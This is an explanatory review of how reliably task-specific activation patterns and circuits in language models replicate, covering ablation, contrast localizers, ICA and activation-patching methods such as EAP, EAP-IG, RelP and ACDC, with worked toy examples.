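# Replicability of task-specific activation patterns in language models

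## What a task-specific activation pattern is and what it means for one to repeat

A task-specific activation pattern is the set of parts in a language model that researchers identify as active during a task, or as needed for it. For a task such as adding two numbers or choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, the set might be two dozen attention heads or twenty thousand neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal computations, often treat such a set as the mechanism the model uses for the task. Whether this is justified depends partly on whether a second search would find roughly the same set. The second search can differ from the first in several ways.

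### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then updates that vector in a series of layers. GPT-3, for instance, has 96 layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as a sum:

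vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector, which researchers call the residual stream, is a running total of everything added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers use whatever earlier layers added. A component in layer 2 can therefore directly affect one in layer 9, so researchers draw connections between layers that are far apart.

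Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. A well-understood kind is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in models of many sizes. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head attends to "sat", the token after the first "cat", and makes it more likely as the next token.

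The other half of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Each of its neurons produces one number, called its activation. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

Neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated inputs. A single neuron may activate for both French text and Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Researchers try to address this by training a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to turn a model's activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the originals. Each entry in the list is a learned feature, which ideally has one meaning, though Rai and colleagues caution that sparsity does not guarantee this.

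"Unit" can mean any of these, or a connection between them, and "component" means an attention head or a whole MLP block. The choice greatly changes what a pattern looks like. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons, so the "top 10% of units" could be 23 components or more than 20,000 neurons.

### Active units and necessary units

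There are two common ways to decide that a unit belongs to a task. One is to look for units that are more active during the task than during something else. The other is to remove the contribution of some units, which is called ablation, and see whether performance changes.

These can give different answers, as a toy example shows. Suppose a model has three units, A, B and C, and answers an addition problem correctly when the right answer scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer. Suppose the right answer's lead is B + 2C − 6. With the activations below, the lead on addition prompts is 3 + 4 − 6 = 1, so the model is right.

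| Unit | Activation on addition prompts | Activation on other prompts | Lead on addition prompts with the unit set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 1 (still right) |
| B | 3 | 3 | −2 (wrong) |
| C | 2 | 0 | −3 (wrong) |

Someone comparing activity would report units A and C, while someone removing units would report B and C. A is the most task-active of the three but doesn't contribute to the answer. B has the same activation on every prompt, but the model fails without it.

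In real models, the units most active on a task may contribute little to performing it. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for units that were most active on stories about false beliefs or on hard arithmetic, then set the top 1% to zero in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. This reduced accuracy on related benchmarks no more than removing random units did. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the *least* active units did significantly more damage. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates learned features that respond to a concept in the input from those that influence the output. It reports that amplifying a feature that only responds to the input has little effect on what the model writes. *Towards falsifiable interpretability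 research* (2020) reviews earlier experiments on neural networks in which removing highly selective units one at a time did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Language models also contain units like B. A few values in the residual stream, known as massive activations, are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and hardly depend on the input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, set the six largest to zero in Pythia 160M, a small open model. Accuracy dropped from 41.2% to 21.1%, whereas zeroing six random activations left it at 40.6%. A comparison of activity between tasks would probably miss all six massive activations.

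Selecting units by their effect can give a much cleaner result. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) chose neurons by estimated causal effect. Ablating the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Jamaa and colleagues used other models, tasks and units, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, this result suggests that the failure of an activity-based pattern is weak evidence that a model lacks specialised units.

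Whether an activation counts as "necessary" also depends on what replaces it. The usual options are zero, the unit's average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt. In the toy model, B's average is 3, so replacing B with its average changes nothing and B no longer looks necessary. Likewise, earlier work that Fahradyan and colleagues summarise found that replacing massive activations with their averages did negligible harm. Replacing a unit with zero can instead make it look necessary when it isn't. The unit may never be zero in normal use, so performance may fall because the model is in a state unlike anything in its training. Averages can cause this problem too. If a component's outputs lie around a circle, their average is at the centre, where no real output falls.

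Units that are necessary for a task may not be sufficient for it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a drop in performance does not prove that the removed units could do the task by themselves, or that the search found everything relevant.

### Tasks, circuits and faithfulness

A task is a label that researchers make concrete with a dataset. In "indirect object identification", for example, the model sees "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To study this task, researchers generate many such sentences by putting different names, places and objects into a few fixed frames, called templates. They normally pick a task that the model already does well, since poor accuracy may mean that there is no settled mechanism to find. Strictly speaking, they find a pattern for that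 dataset rather than for the task as a whole. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, go further and question whether a task that people can phrase in countless ways has a single mechanism.

Many studies go beyond listing units and look for a circuit, a small subgraph of the model's components and connections that is responsible for a behaviour. The first study of indirect object identification found a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and gave each a role, such as copying the right name to the end of the sentence.

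The standard check on a circuit is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Wu and colleagues define this as the shift in behaviour the circuit produces between two prompts, divided by the shift the full model produces. For example, "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" calls for a plural one. The measure of behaviour is the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs. If it is −0.5 for the full model on the plural prompt and 0.5 on the singular prompt, the full model's shift is 1.0. To test the circuit, researchers run the model on the singular prompt but hold every connection outside the circuit at its value from the plural prompt. If the measure then rises from −0.5 to only 0.3, the circuit has produced a shift of 0.8, and its faithfulness is 0.8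 / 1.0 = 0.8, where 1 is a perfect score.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, instead measure faithfulness by how often the circuit and the full model give different answers, so figures from the two papers are not interchangeable. More importantly for replication, they stress that several distinct circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well, and that the reported circuit depends on the search procedure as well as the model. Researchers therefore still need to repeat the search, even when a circuit has a good faithfulness score.

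### Measuring whether two patterns match

The usual measure of agreement between two sets of units is the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one search returns units {1, 2, 3, 4} and another returns {3, 4, 5, 6}, the sets share two of six distinct units (3 and 4), so their Jaccard index is 2/6, or about 0.33. The index ranges from 0 for sets with no units in common to 1 for identical sets.

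The index is lower than many people would expect. Half of each set in the example also appears in the other, but the score is 0.33, not 0.5. Two sets of equal size that share 73% of their members would score about 0.57. A difference in size also lowers the score, so a set of four units entirely inside a set of eight scores only 0.5. A score means little without knowing how much two random sets would overlap, which depends on the share of the model each one takes up.

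### What "repeats" can mean

Running the same search on the same model with the same prompts is not a replication, because a matching result shows that the code works but is no evidence that the pattern belongs to the task. A trained model is a fixed calculation, so its activations will be the same each time, apart from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its last digits, and that order may depend on the hardware or on how many prompts the computer processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this can change the words a model produces even when it always picks the most likely token. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard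 deviation of 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and did not vary at all in a 32-bit format. Such differences grow over thousands of generated tokens, so they have much less chance to build up in a search that makes a single pass over short prompts.

A real test has to change something, and studies differ in what they change.

Li and Subramani extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and ask how many units recur across prompts. An average over the whole dataset can hide how rarely two prompts use the same units.

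One way to test whether a pattern repeats is to draw fresh samples of prompts, so that the templates stay the same but the sentences change. Wu and colleagues draw four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, run the search on each, and compare all six pairs of results. Méloux and colleagues resample their dataset 100 times with replacement.

To test whether a pattern repeats across analysis settings, a researcher keeps the model and prompts fixed and varies choices such as how to score units or whether to combine scores by mean or median. If the pattern changes a lot, it depends substantially on those choices.

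A pattern can repeat across prompts that are worded differently but set the same task, at least to a human reader. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), an average of 73% of the attention heads of interest for a task were the same whether the prompt gave examples or instructions.

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. A new seed gives a separately trained model, which may do the task equally well in a different way. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that copies of Pythia-14M, a very small model, trained with different seeds followed similar paths as they improved at telling apart the meanings of ambiguous words, but that the key attention heads sat in different layers. A Jaccard index on unit numbers is not enough to compare such models, because head 5 in one model has no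 particular relation to head 5 in another.

*Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlap "across seeds", but it uses the seeds to repeat circuit selection on the same unchanged model. That is a much easier test than retraining the model with different seeds.

A pattern that passes one of these tests may fail another. For example, it could stay almost the same for every new sample from one template but not recur when someone rephrases the question.

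### Universality, and what depends on it

The broadest version of the question is whether different models form similar features and circuits. The universality hypothesis is that they do. Rai and colleagues treat universality as a matter of degree, and apply the idea to different tasks within one model as well as to different models. Much of the detailed work on circuits uses small models. If the hypothesis holds, those findings may transfer to much larger models, but if it doesn't, researchers have to study each new model from scratch.

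Several proposed uses of interpretability depend on patterns that repeat. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists monitoring AI systems for unsafe reasoning, controlling their behaviour and predicting what they will do among these uses. A monitor that checks for a known internal pattern could miss the same behaviour when a user words the request differently. Editing a model also requires the pattern to be fairly specific to its task. Li and Subramani raise this point about methods that change a model's stored facts or intervene for safety, because altering units that also serve other tasks will have side effects. Steering, which adjusts internal activations to change what a model does, may also fail when the wording changes. Wu and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict its results on templates that the original search did not cover. An explanation of how one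 trained model does arithmetic may be accurate for that model alone, but it must also hold for others to support a claim about language models in general.

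## Finding active units by contrasting prompts

The most direct way to look for a task-specific pattern is to run a model on prompts that involve a task and on prompts that don't, then list the units whose activity differs. Neuroscientists have mapped brains this way for about three decades, and several research groups have applied their experimental designs to language models.

### The block design

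In functional MRI, a person does a task in blocks, with rest or another activity in between. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers test each voxel separately to see whether its signal follows the on/off pattern of the task. The voxels that pass this test form a map of "active" tissue.

In *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) applied this design to Galactica-125M, a language model that Meta built for scientific text. It was roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the largest models at the time. The researchers recorded 259,744 values output by the model's layers instead of voxels, and treated each successive token the model generated as the equivalent of a successive scan.

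Five experiments each used "on" blocks about a single topic: political science, medical imaging, paleontology, archaeology or pathology. GPT-4 wrote 100 short prompts on each topic, with instructions not to use any word more than ten times in a list. It also wrote six lists of prompts on miscellaneous other subjects for the "off" blocks. Each experiment alternated 11 off blocks with 10 on blocks, and each block was a single prompt from which the model under study generated up to 10 tokens. In two further experiments, the on blocks had no common topic. One used strings of random words, and the other used more miscellaneous prompts. The researchers ran all seven experiments five times, with different prompts in each run.

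For each recorded value they then fitted a simple linear model:

activation = baseline + effect × task + error

Here "task" is 1 for tokens from on blocks and 0 for tokens from off blocks. The fitted baseline is the unit's average over off tokens, and the effect is its average over on tokens minus that baseline. If a unit averages 1.0 on miscellaneous prompts and 1.5 on pathology prompts, the baseline is 1.0 and the effect is 0.5. The order of the blocks doesn't affect the calculation, so for a language model the block design amounts to comparing two groups of tokens. Timing matters in a scanner because blood oxygen lags behind neural activity. But Galactica processed each prompt in a separate call, so nothing could carry over from one block to the next.

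With 259,744 comparisons, some units will appear to differ by luck. At a p-value threshold of 0.0001, about 26 would pass even if the topic had no effect on any of them. Nencka and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.0001 / 259,744 ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰

If the test's assumptions hold, the chance of even one false positive in an experiment is then at most 1 in 10,000. If every block yields the full 10 tokens, a unit's two averages must differ by about 0.9 times its token-to-token standard deviation for it to pass. The unit in the example would pass if its standard deviation were 0.5 but not if it were 0.6. This strict threshold will also discard many units with small but real effects.

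### What the Galactica experiment found

Every topic produced a set of active units, and some sets were much larger than others. Sets from two runs on the same topic overlapped far more than sets from two topics within a run. Between topics, medical imaging and pathology overlapped most, and paleontology and archaeology also overlapped considerably. Nencka and colleagues present the overlaps as Venn diagrams, without a Jaccard index or a chance level, which makes them hard to compare with later results.

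They also tested whether the active units could reveal the topic of new prompts. They set one run aside and, for each topic, collected the units that were active in at least three of the other four runs. They call this set a template, though it has nothing to do with sentence templates, so "reference set" is a clearer name. Each topic in the held-out run then received a score against every reference set:

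score = active units that are in the reference set / all units in the reference set

If 75 units of a 100-unit reference set are active, for example, the score is 75%. For all five topics, the correct reference set had the highest score. Five independent random guesses among five options would all be right once in 3,125 attempts on average. A fixed cut-off of 70% also worked for four of the topics, but not for political science. The two experiments without a topic had empty reference sets, because no unit was active in three of the four runs.

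Active units outside the reference set do not affect this score, so a topic that activates very many units could score well against every reference set. This is a reason to prefer the highest score to a fixed cut-off.

### How far the result goes

The "tasks" in this experiment are subject areas, since Galactica continued a short piece of text in every block and only the subject matter changed. The result supports the claim that some units respond consistently to a subject, but it provides little evidence about whether a model has a particular set of units for an operation such as addition or resolving a pronoun. Identifying topics is also a fairly easy test, since a program that only counted words could probably distinguish paleontology from political science. If the recordings included the model's final layer, which scores every possible next token, some of the "active" units may just be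 the scores for words like "fossil".

The five runs used new prompts but the same trained model. In brain studies, researchers usually repeat an experiment to find out whether the result holds for other people, and the closest equivalent here would be to train Galactica again from a new seed. The runs therefore support the finding that units recur with fresh prompts, but not claims about language models in general, or even about a second Galactica.

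The statistical test treats every token as a separate observation, but tokens from one block continue the same prompt and each depends on the ones before it. Nencka and colleagues acknowledge that the model's attention mechanism may make successive values correlated. If units kept exactly the same value throughout each block, the 210 tokens would contain only 21 independent measurements. Roughly 1 in 15 units with no real response to the topic would then pass the corrected threshold, producing around 17,000 false positives instead of almost none.

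The experiment with miscellaneous prompts in both kinds of block is a good check on this, because it has the same dependence between tokens but no topic to detect. It produced few active units in each run, and none recurred in three of the four runs. The dependence makes the p-values unreliable as probabilities, but it probably doesn't explain the overlap between runs or the successful identification of topics.

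In the random-word experiment, no units consistently responded differently to strings of random words than to normal prompts. This result is more puzzling, because one would expect many units to do so. The threshold may have been too strict, or the model may have produced similar text after both kinds of prompt. Another possible explanation is that the method mainly detects words that a set of prompts has in common, and strings of random words have no shared vocabulary.

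Shared vocabulary is a particular problem for interpreting the overlap between medical imaging and pathology. Nencka and colleagues suggest that the overlap reflects overlapping semantic representations, but words such as "tissue" and "tumour" suit both subjects, and the limit of ten uses applied to each list separately. The overlap is a sound observation, but the experiment can't separate the effect of related meanings from that of shared words. Doing so would require prompts that vary the two independently.

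Nencka and colleagues propose using such networks to monitor a model for misaligned behaviour, and to shrink a model by removing everything outside the network for a task. Monitoring requires only activity that reliably accompanies the behaviour, but shrinking the model is safe only if the task doesn't depend on the removed units. The researchers did not remove any units to test this.

### The language network

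AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, combined a contrast with ablation. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas with a "localizer", a short experiment in which people read sentences and strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the same 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings, each 12 items long. They recorded the output of every transformer block at the end of each sentence or string. In a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 dimensions, this gives 131,072 units.

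They scored each unit with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference, and kept the 1% of units with the highest scores. Unlike the threshold in the Galactica method, which returned no units for random words, this ranking always returns 1% of the units, even if none of them truly distinguishes the two conditions. A further test is therefore needed to show that the selected units matter.

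A further test ablated the selected units in 10 models, by setting them to zero, and compared the damage with that from ablating random units. Averaged over the 10 models and three sets of language tests, the score was 73.3% with no ablation, 44.8% without the top 1% of language units and 70.9% without a random 1%. The loss from ablating language units ranged from 13 percentage points in GPT2-XL to 39 in LLaMA-2-13B. Several models fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on BLiMP, one of the tests, which involves picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. Models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish after the ablation.

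The units also responded as expected to new material. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled sentences and for grammatical sentences with made-up content words, and least active for scrambled non-words. They were more active for ordinary language than for equations or C++ code. These results make it unlikely that the selection merely reflects quirks of the original 480 strings.

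It is less clear that these units form a network specifically for language. Every task for a language model is presented as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. A person with damage to the brain's language areas, by contrast, may still be able to do arithmetic. Ablating a model's language units therefore wouldn't show whether they serve language specifically or are necessary for the model to work at all.

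*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* objects more specifically that a search for large differences in activation may select outlier neurons, whose activations can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Setting these outliers to zero would wreck the model whatever their function, as zeroing massive activations did in Pythia 160M. A random 1% of units is a weak control because it will usually miss most of the outliers.

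The objection is reasonable but probably overstated, since the t-test accounts for a unit's variability and a large activation alone doesn't produce a high score. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The researchers used almost the same method on 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, contrasting grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. For each phenomenon, they split 1,000 sentence pairs in half and selected the top 1% of units from each half. On average across models, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. They then repeated the test using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". If outliers determined the selection, the same units should have come up again, but the overlap fell to 1.03%, about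 what would be expected by chance.

Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Replacing them with their average activation, which is usually less disruptive than setting them to zero, also did more harm than ablating random units. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how consistently the same units were selected for a phenomenon and how much damage ablating them did.

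### Weaker results for reasoning and social inference

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the procedure with localizers for two other brain networks. The "multiple demand" network is active during many kinds of difficult mental work, so they contrasted hard and easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they contrasted 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about misleading photographs or other outdated records. They then ablated the top 1% of units in 10 models trained to follow instructions.

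If the maths units were specialised for difficult problems, removing them should have hurt performance more on harder questions. This happened in three of the 10 models, and removing the social-inference units had the expected effect in four. The results for individual models, given here as percentages of correct answers, were uneven.

| Model and test | No ablation | Localized units ablated | Random units ablated |
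|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, mathematics | 40.3 | 32.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 48.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Mistral-7B, false beliefs | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, false beliefs | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, random units mattered as much as the maths units and far more than the social-inference units. Without the random comparison, the nine-point loss in mathematics would have looked like evidence of a specialised network.

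The small number of stories may be part of the problem. Ten in each group are enough to find the network in a human brain, but they may not be enough for a language model. With groups of this size, 1% of units will have a t-value above about 2.6 by chance, so a ranking of more than 100,000 units can include many that have nothing to do with beliefs.

In the later study by Jamaa and colleagues, which shares two authors with the original, such units mattered no more than random ones. The researchers also found that ablating the units from the arithmetic contrast hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the units from the false-belief contrast. This is strong evidence against calling the false-belief units a theory-of-mind network, at least as this localizer identifies them.

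A larger set of stories may give better results. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built four localizers, covering false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral judgement. Each had 100 new examples per condition, which GPT-5 wrote from the materials of earlier brain studies. Using these localizers, they report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, which the 10-story localizer had not clearly provided. They also allowed for a stricter selection method and changed the content of the stories, so the number of examples may not fully explain the difference. Still, the earlier failures look more like a limitation of the localizer than proof that models have no such units.

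### How the choice of score changes the answer

All these methods assume that a relevant unit's average activation will be higher or lower during the task than on control prompts, but for some relevant units it won't be. A unit that was strongly positive for half the task prompts and strongly negative for the other half could have the same average on both sets of prompts, and an on/off regressor would then miss it.

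In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) searched 17 models for neurons whose activity varied linearly with the size of a number, and found only neurons whose activity steadily rose or fell. When they allowed for curved relationships, they also found neurons in every model that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range. Someone using only the first search might have concluded that models represent numbers in just one way.

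They also looked for neurons that favour one language over another, ranking them by either the difference in activity or a score that estimates each neuron's influence on the output. They found such neurons, but an apparent asymmetry between languages reversed when they switched methods.

Testing units on the data used to select them exaggerates how selective they are, because the search favours units that happened to look selective on those prompts. In one representative model, the most selective neurons for various concepts separated the concept from other material by about 6 standard deviations on the original data but only about 2 on new data. Several did no better than neurons chosen for meaningless, made-up concepts. AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their units on new material, as did Nencka and colleagues.

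### Networks without a task contrast

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs no control prompts. It looks for groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together, on the assumption that each neuron's activity is a mixture of a few hidden signals:

X = AS

X contains the recorded activity, S the hidden signals, and A the weight of each signal in each neuron. Suppose neuron 1 has weights of 0.9 and 0.0 on two signals, neuron 2 has 0.8 and 0.1, and neuron 3 has 0.1 and 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.5, neurons 1 and 2 form one network and neuron 3 belongs to another. Only X is known at the start, so the algorithm estimates S and A by looking for signals that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. A mixture of independent signals tends to have a more bell-shaped distribution than the signals themselves, so the algorithm searches for the combinations of recorded activity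 with the least bell-shaped distributions.

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to the outputs of MLP blocks while three models processed news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They extracted 10 reference networks from pooled samples, then analysed 100 further samples one at a time and counted the networks that resembled a reference. They found 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B across all reference networks and kinds of text.

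A match required a Jaccard index above 0.2. Two networks of 30 neurons reach 0.2 when they share 10, which leaves two-thirds of each network unmatched. That overlap is still far more than chance in GPT-2, where Liu and colleagues recorded 9,216 neurons and two random sets of 30 would usually share none. They attribute the decline in larger models to a finer division of functions, which 10 components and short texts can't capture. That may be right, but they did not test it, and the counts would fit equally well if networks recurred less in those models.

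Some of the networks were clearly important. Masking all 10 networks in GPT-2, which contain less than 2% of its neurons, lowered accuracy on a sentiment test from 92% to 54%, while masking a random 15% of neurons left it at 91%. The effect of masking varied greatly between individual networks. On a news classification task where the intact model scored 86%, masking one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57%, but masking another of 37 left it at 85%. In the two larger models, masking often reduced scores to zero because the models could no longer write coherent answers. This suggests that the networks contain neurons the models need for almost everything, and outliers could again be responsible.

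ICA can show that neurons act together, but not what they do. To link a network to a task, researchers still have to compare its activity across tasks or remove it and measure the effects. Some applications don't need that link. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses a related form of ICA to decide which neurons to keep when shrinking a model. *FNF* (2026) compares networks between models to judge whether the models belong to the same family, which relies on the networks being similar within a family and different between families.

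## Finding the units a task depends on

A unit's activity during a task is a poor indicator of whether the task depends on it, so most research on circuits ranks units by their effect on the output. The basic experiment is activation patching, in which researchers replace one activation with its value from a different prompt and measure how much the output changes.

### Activation patching

The experiment needs a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. For indirect object identification, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used a clean prompt about Mary and John's trip to the store that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The corrupted prompt has a third name, such as "Sally", in place of the second "John". The clean prompt calls for "Mary", while the corrupted one makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The researchers then run the model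 three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and they record its output.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the corrupted prompt, and they store its activations.
3. In the patched run, it processes the clean prompt again, but they overwrite one unit's activation with the stored value. Everything downstream of that unit then recomputes.

The usual output measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.

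score = logit difference in the clean run − logit difference in the patched run

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If patching one attention head lowers it to 1.8, the head's score is 1.2, or 40% of the gap. A negative score means the head was shifting the output away from the right answer.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a clean activation into the corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this tests whether a unit is sufficient, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one removes the answer, and restoring only one doesn't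 bring it back.

In GPT-2 Small, the main "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the main ones. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tested the heads' separate effects. The main heads scored only 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers repeated the test with some downstream components held at their clean values, so that these couldn't compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Ranking units by their separate effects can therefore put a backup above the unit the model normally uses.

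### Estimating the scores with gradients

Exact patching is slow because it tests each unit in a separate run. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components, so testing them all on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs.

A gradient offers a shortcut. It is the rate at which the output measure would change if an activation moved slightly, and a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every activation. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used this to score edges, a method they called edge attribution patching (EAP):

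EAP score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient at the clean input

For an edge from component u to component v, the activation is u's output and the gradient is with respect to v's input. Both are vectors, so their product is a dot product. Scoring all the edges takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

EAP assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two activations, which can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a model's output is min(a, 1), which rises with a until a = 1 and then stays flat. If a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, the true effect of patching a is 1 − 0 = 1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the EAP score is 3 × 0 = 0. Using the gradient at the corrupted input would give 3 × 1 = 3, which is also wrong.

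Hanna and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over a series of blends of the two inputs. This is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

EAP-IG score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × (1/m) × Σ gradient at [corrupted input + (k/m) × (clean input − corrupted input)], for k = 1 to m

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. With very many steps, its average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the true effect. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which here puts a at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first point has a gradient of 1, so the score would be 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. The example also assumes that a changes at a steady rate as the inputs blend. Wu and colleagues propose a related method, CEAP, and regard EAP-IG as a noisy version of it.

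Errors of this kind are common in real models. On a Python documentation completion task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching scores. EAP still recovered known circuits better than earlier automated methods on two of three tasks, but a circuit that overlaps with a known one can be unfaithful. When Hanna and colleagues used EAP to find a circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the model needs. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks in the study. On indirect object identification, however, the faithfulness of EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while that of exact patching's circuits quickly passed 0.8.

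### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) addresses the same problem with a single backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides a network's output among the parts that contributed to it. The method treats the model's non-linear parts as fixed multipliers during the backward pass. For example, it keeps the attention weights at their values from the clean run.

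In the toy model, the same idea means treating min(3, 1) as 3 times a fixed multiplier of 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The score isn't always exact. If a were 2 on the corrupted input, the true effect would be 0, but the score would be (3 − 2) × 1/3, or about 0.33.

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP scores had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching scores over 100 prompt pairs, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. To use RelP, researchers have to choose suitable propagation rules for each model architecture.

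### ACDC

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) removes edges one at a time instead of giving each a separate score. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed it to automate what researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the whole model and works back from the output towards the input. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge with its corrupted value and removes that edge permanently if

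D(model, circuit without the edge) − D(model, circuit with the edge) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that may match the model less closely.

ACDC doesn't restore the edges it removes, so it can handle some of the redundancy that separate scores miss. If two edges do the same job, ACDC may remove the first, but the second then becomes necessary and stays. Which one it keeps depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The method needs a run for every edge it tests. Syed and colleagues suggest using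 EAP to discard most edges before running ACDC on the rest.

### The analyst's choices

Two people who use the same method can still get different circuits, because they must also choose the prompts, replacement values, output measure, units, averaging method and cut-off.

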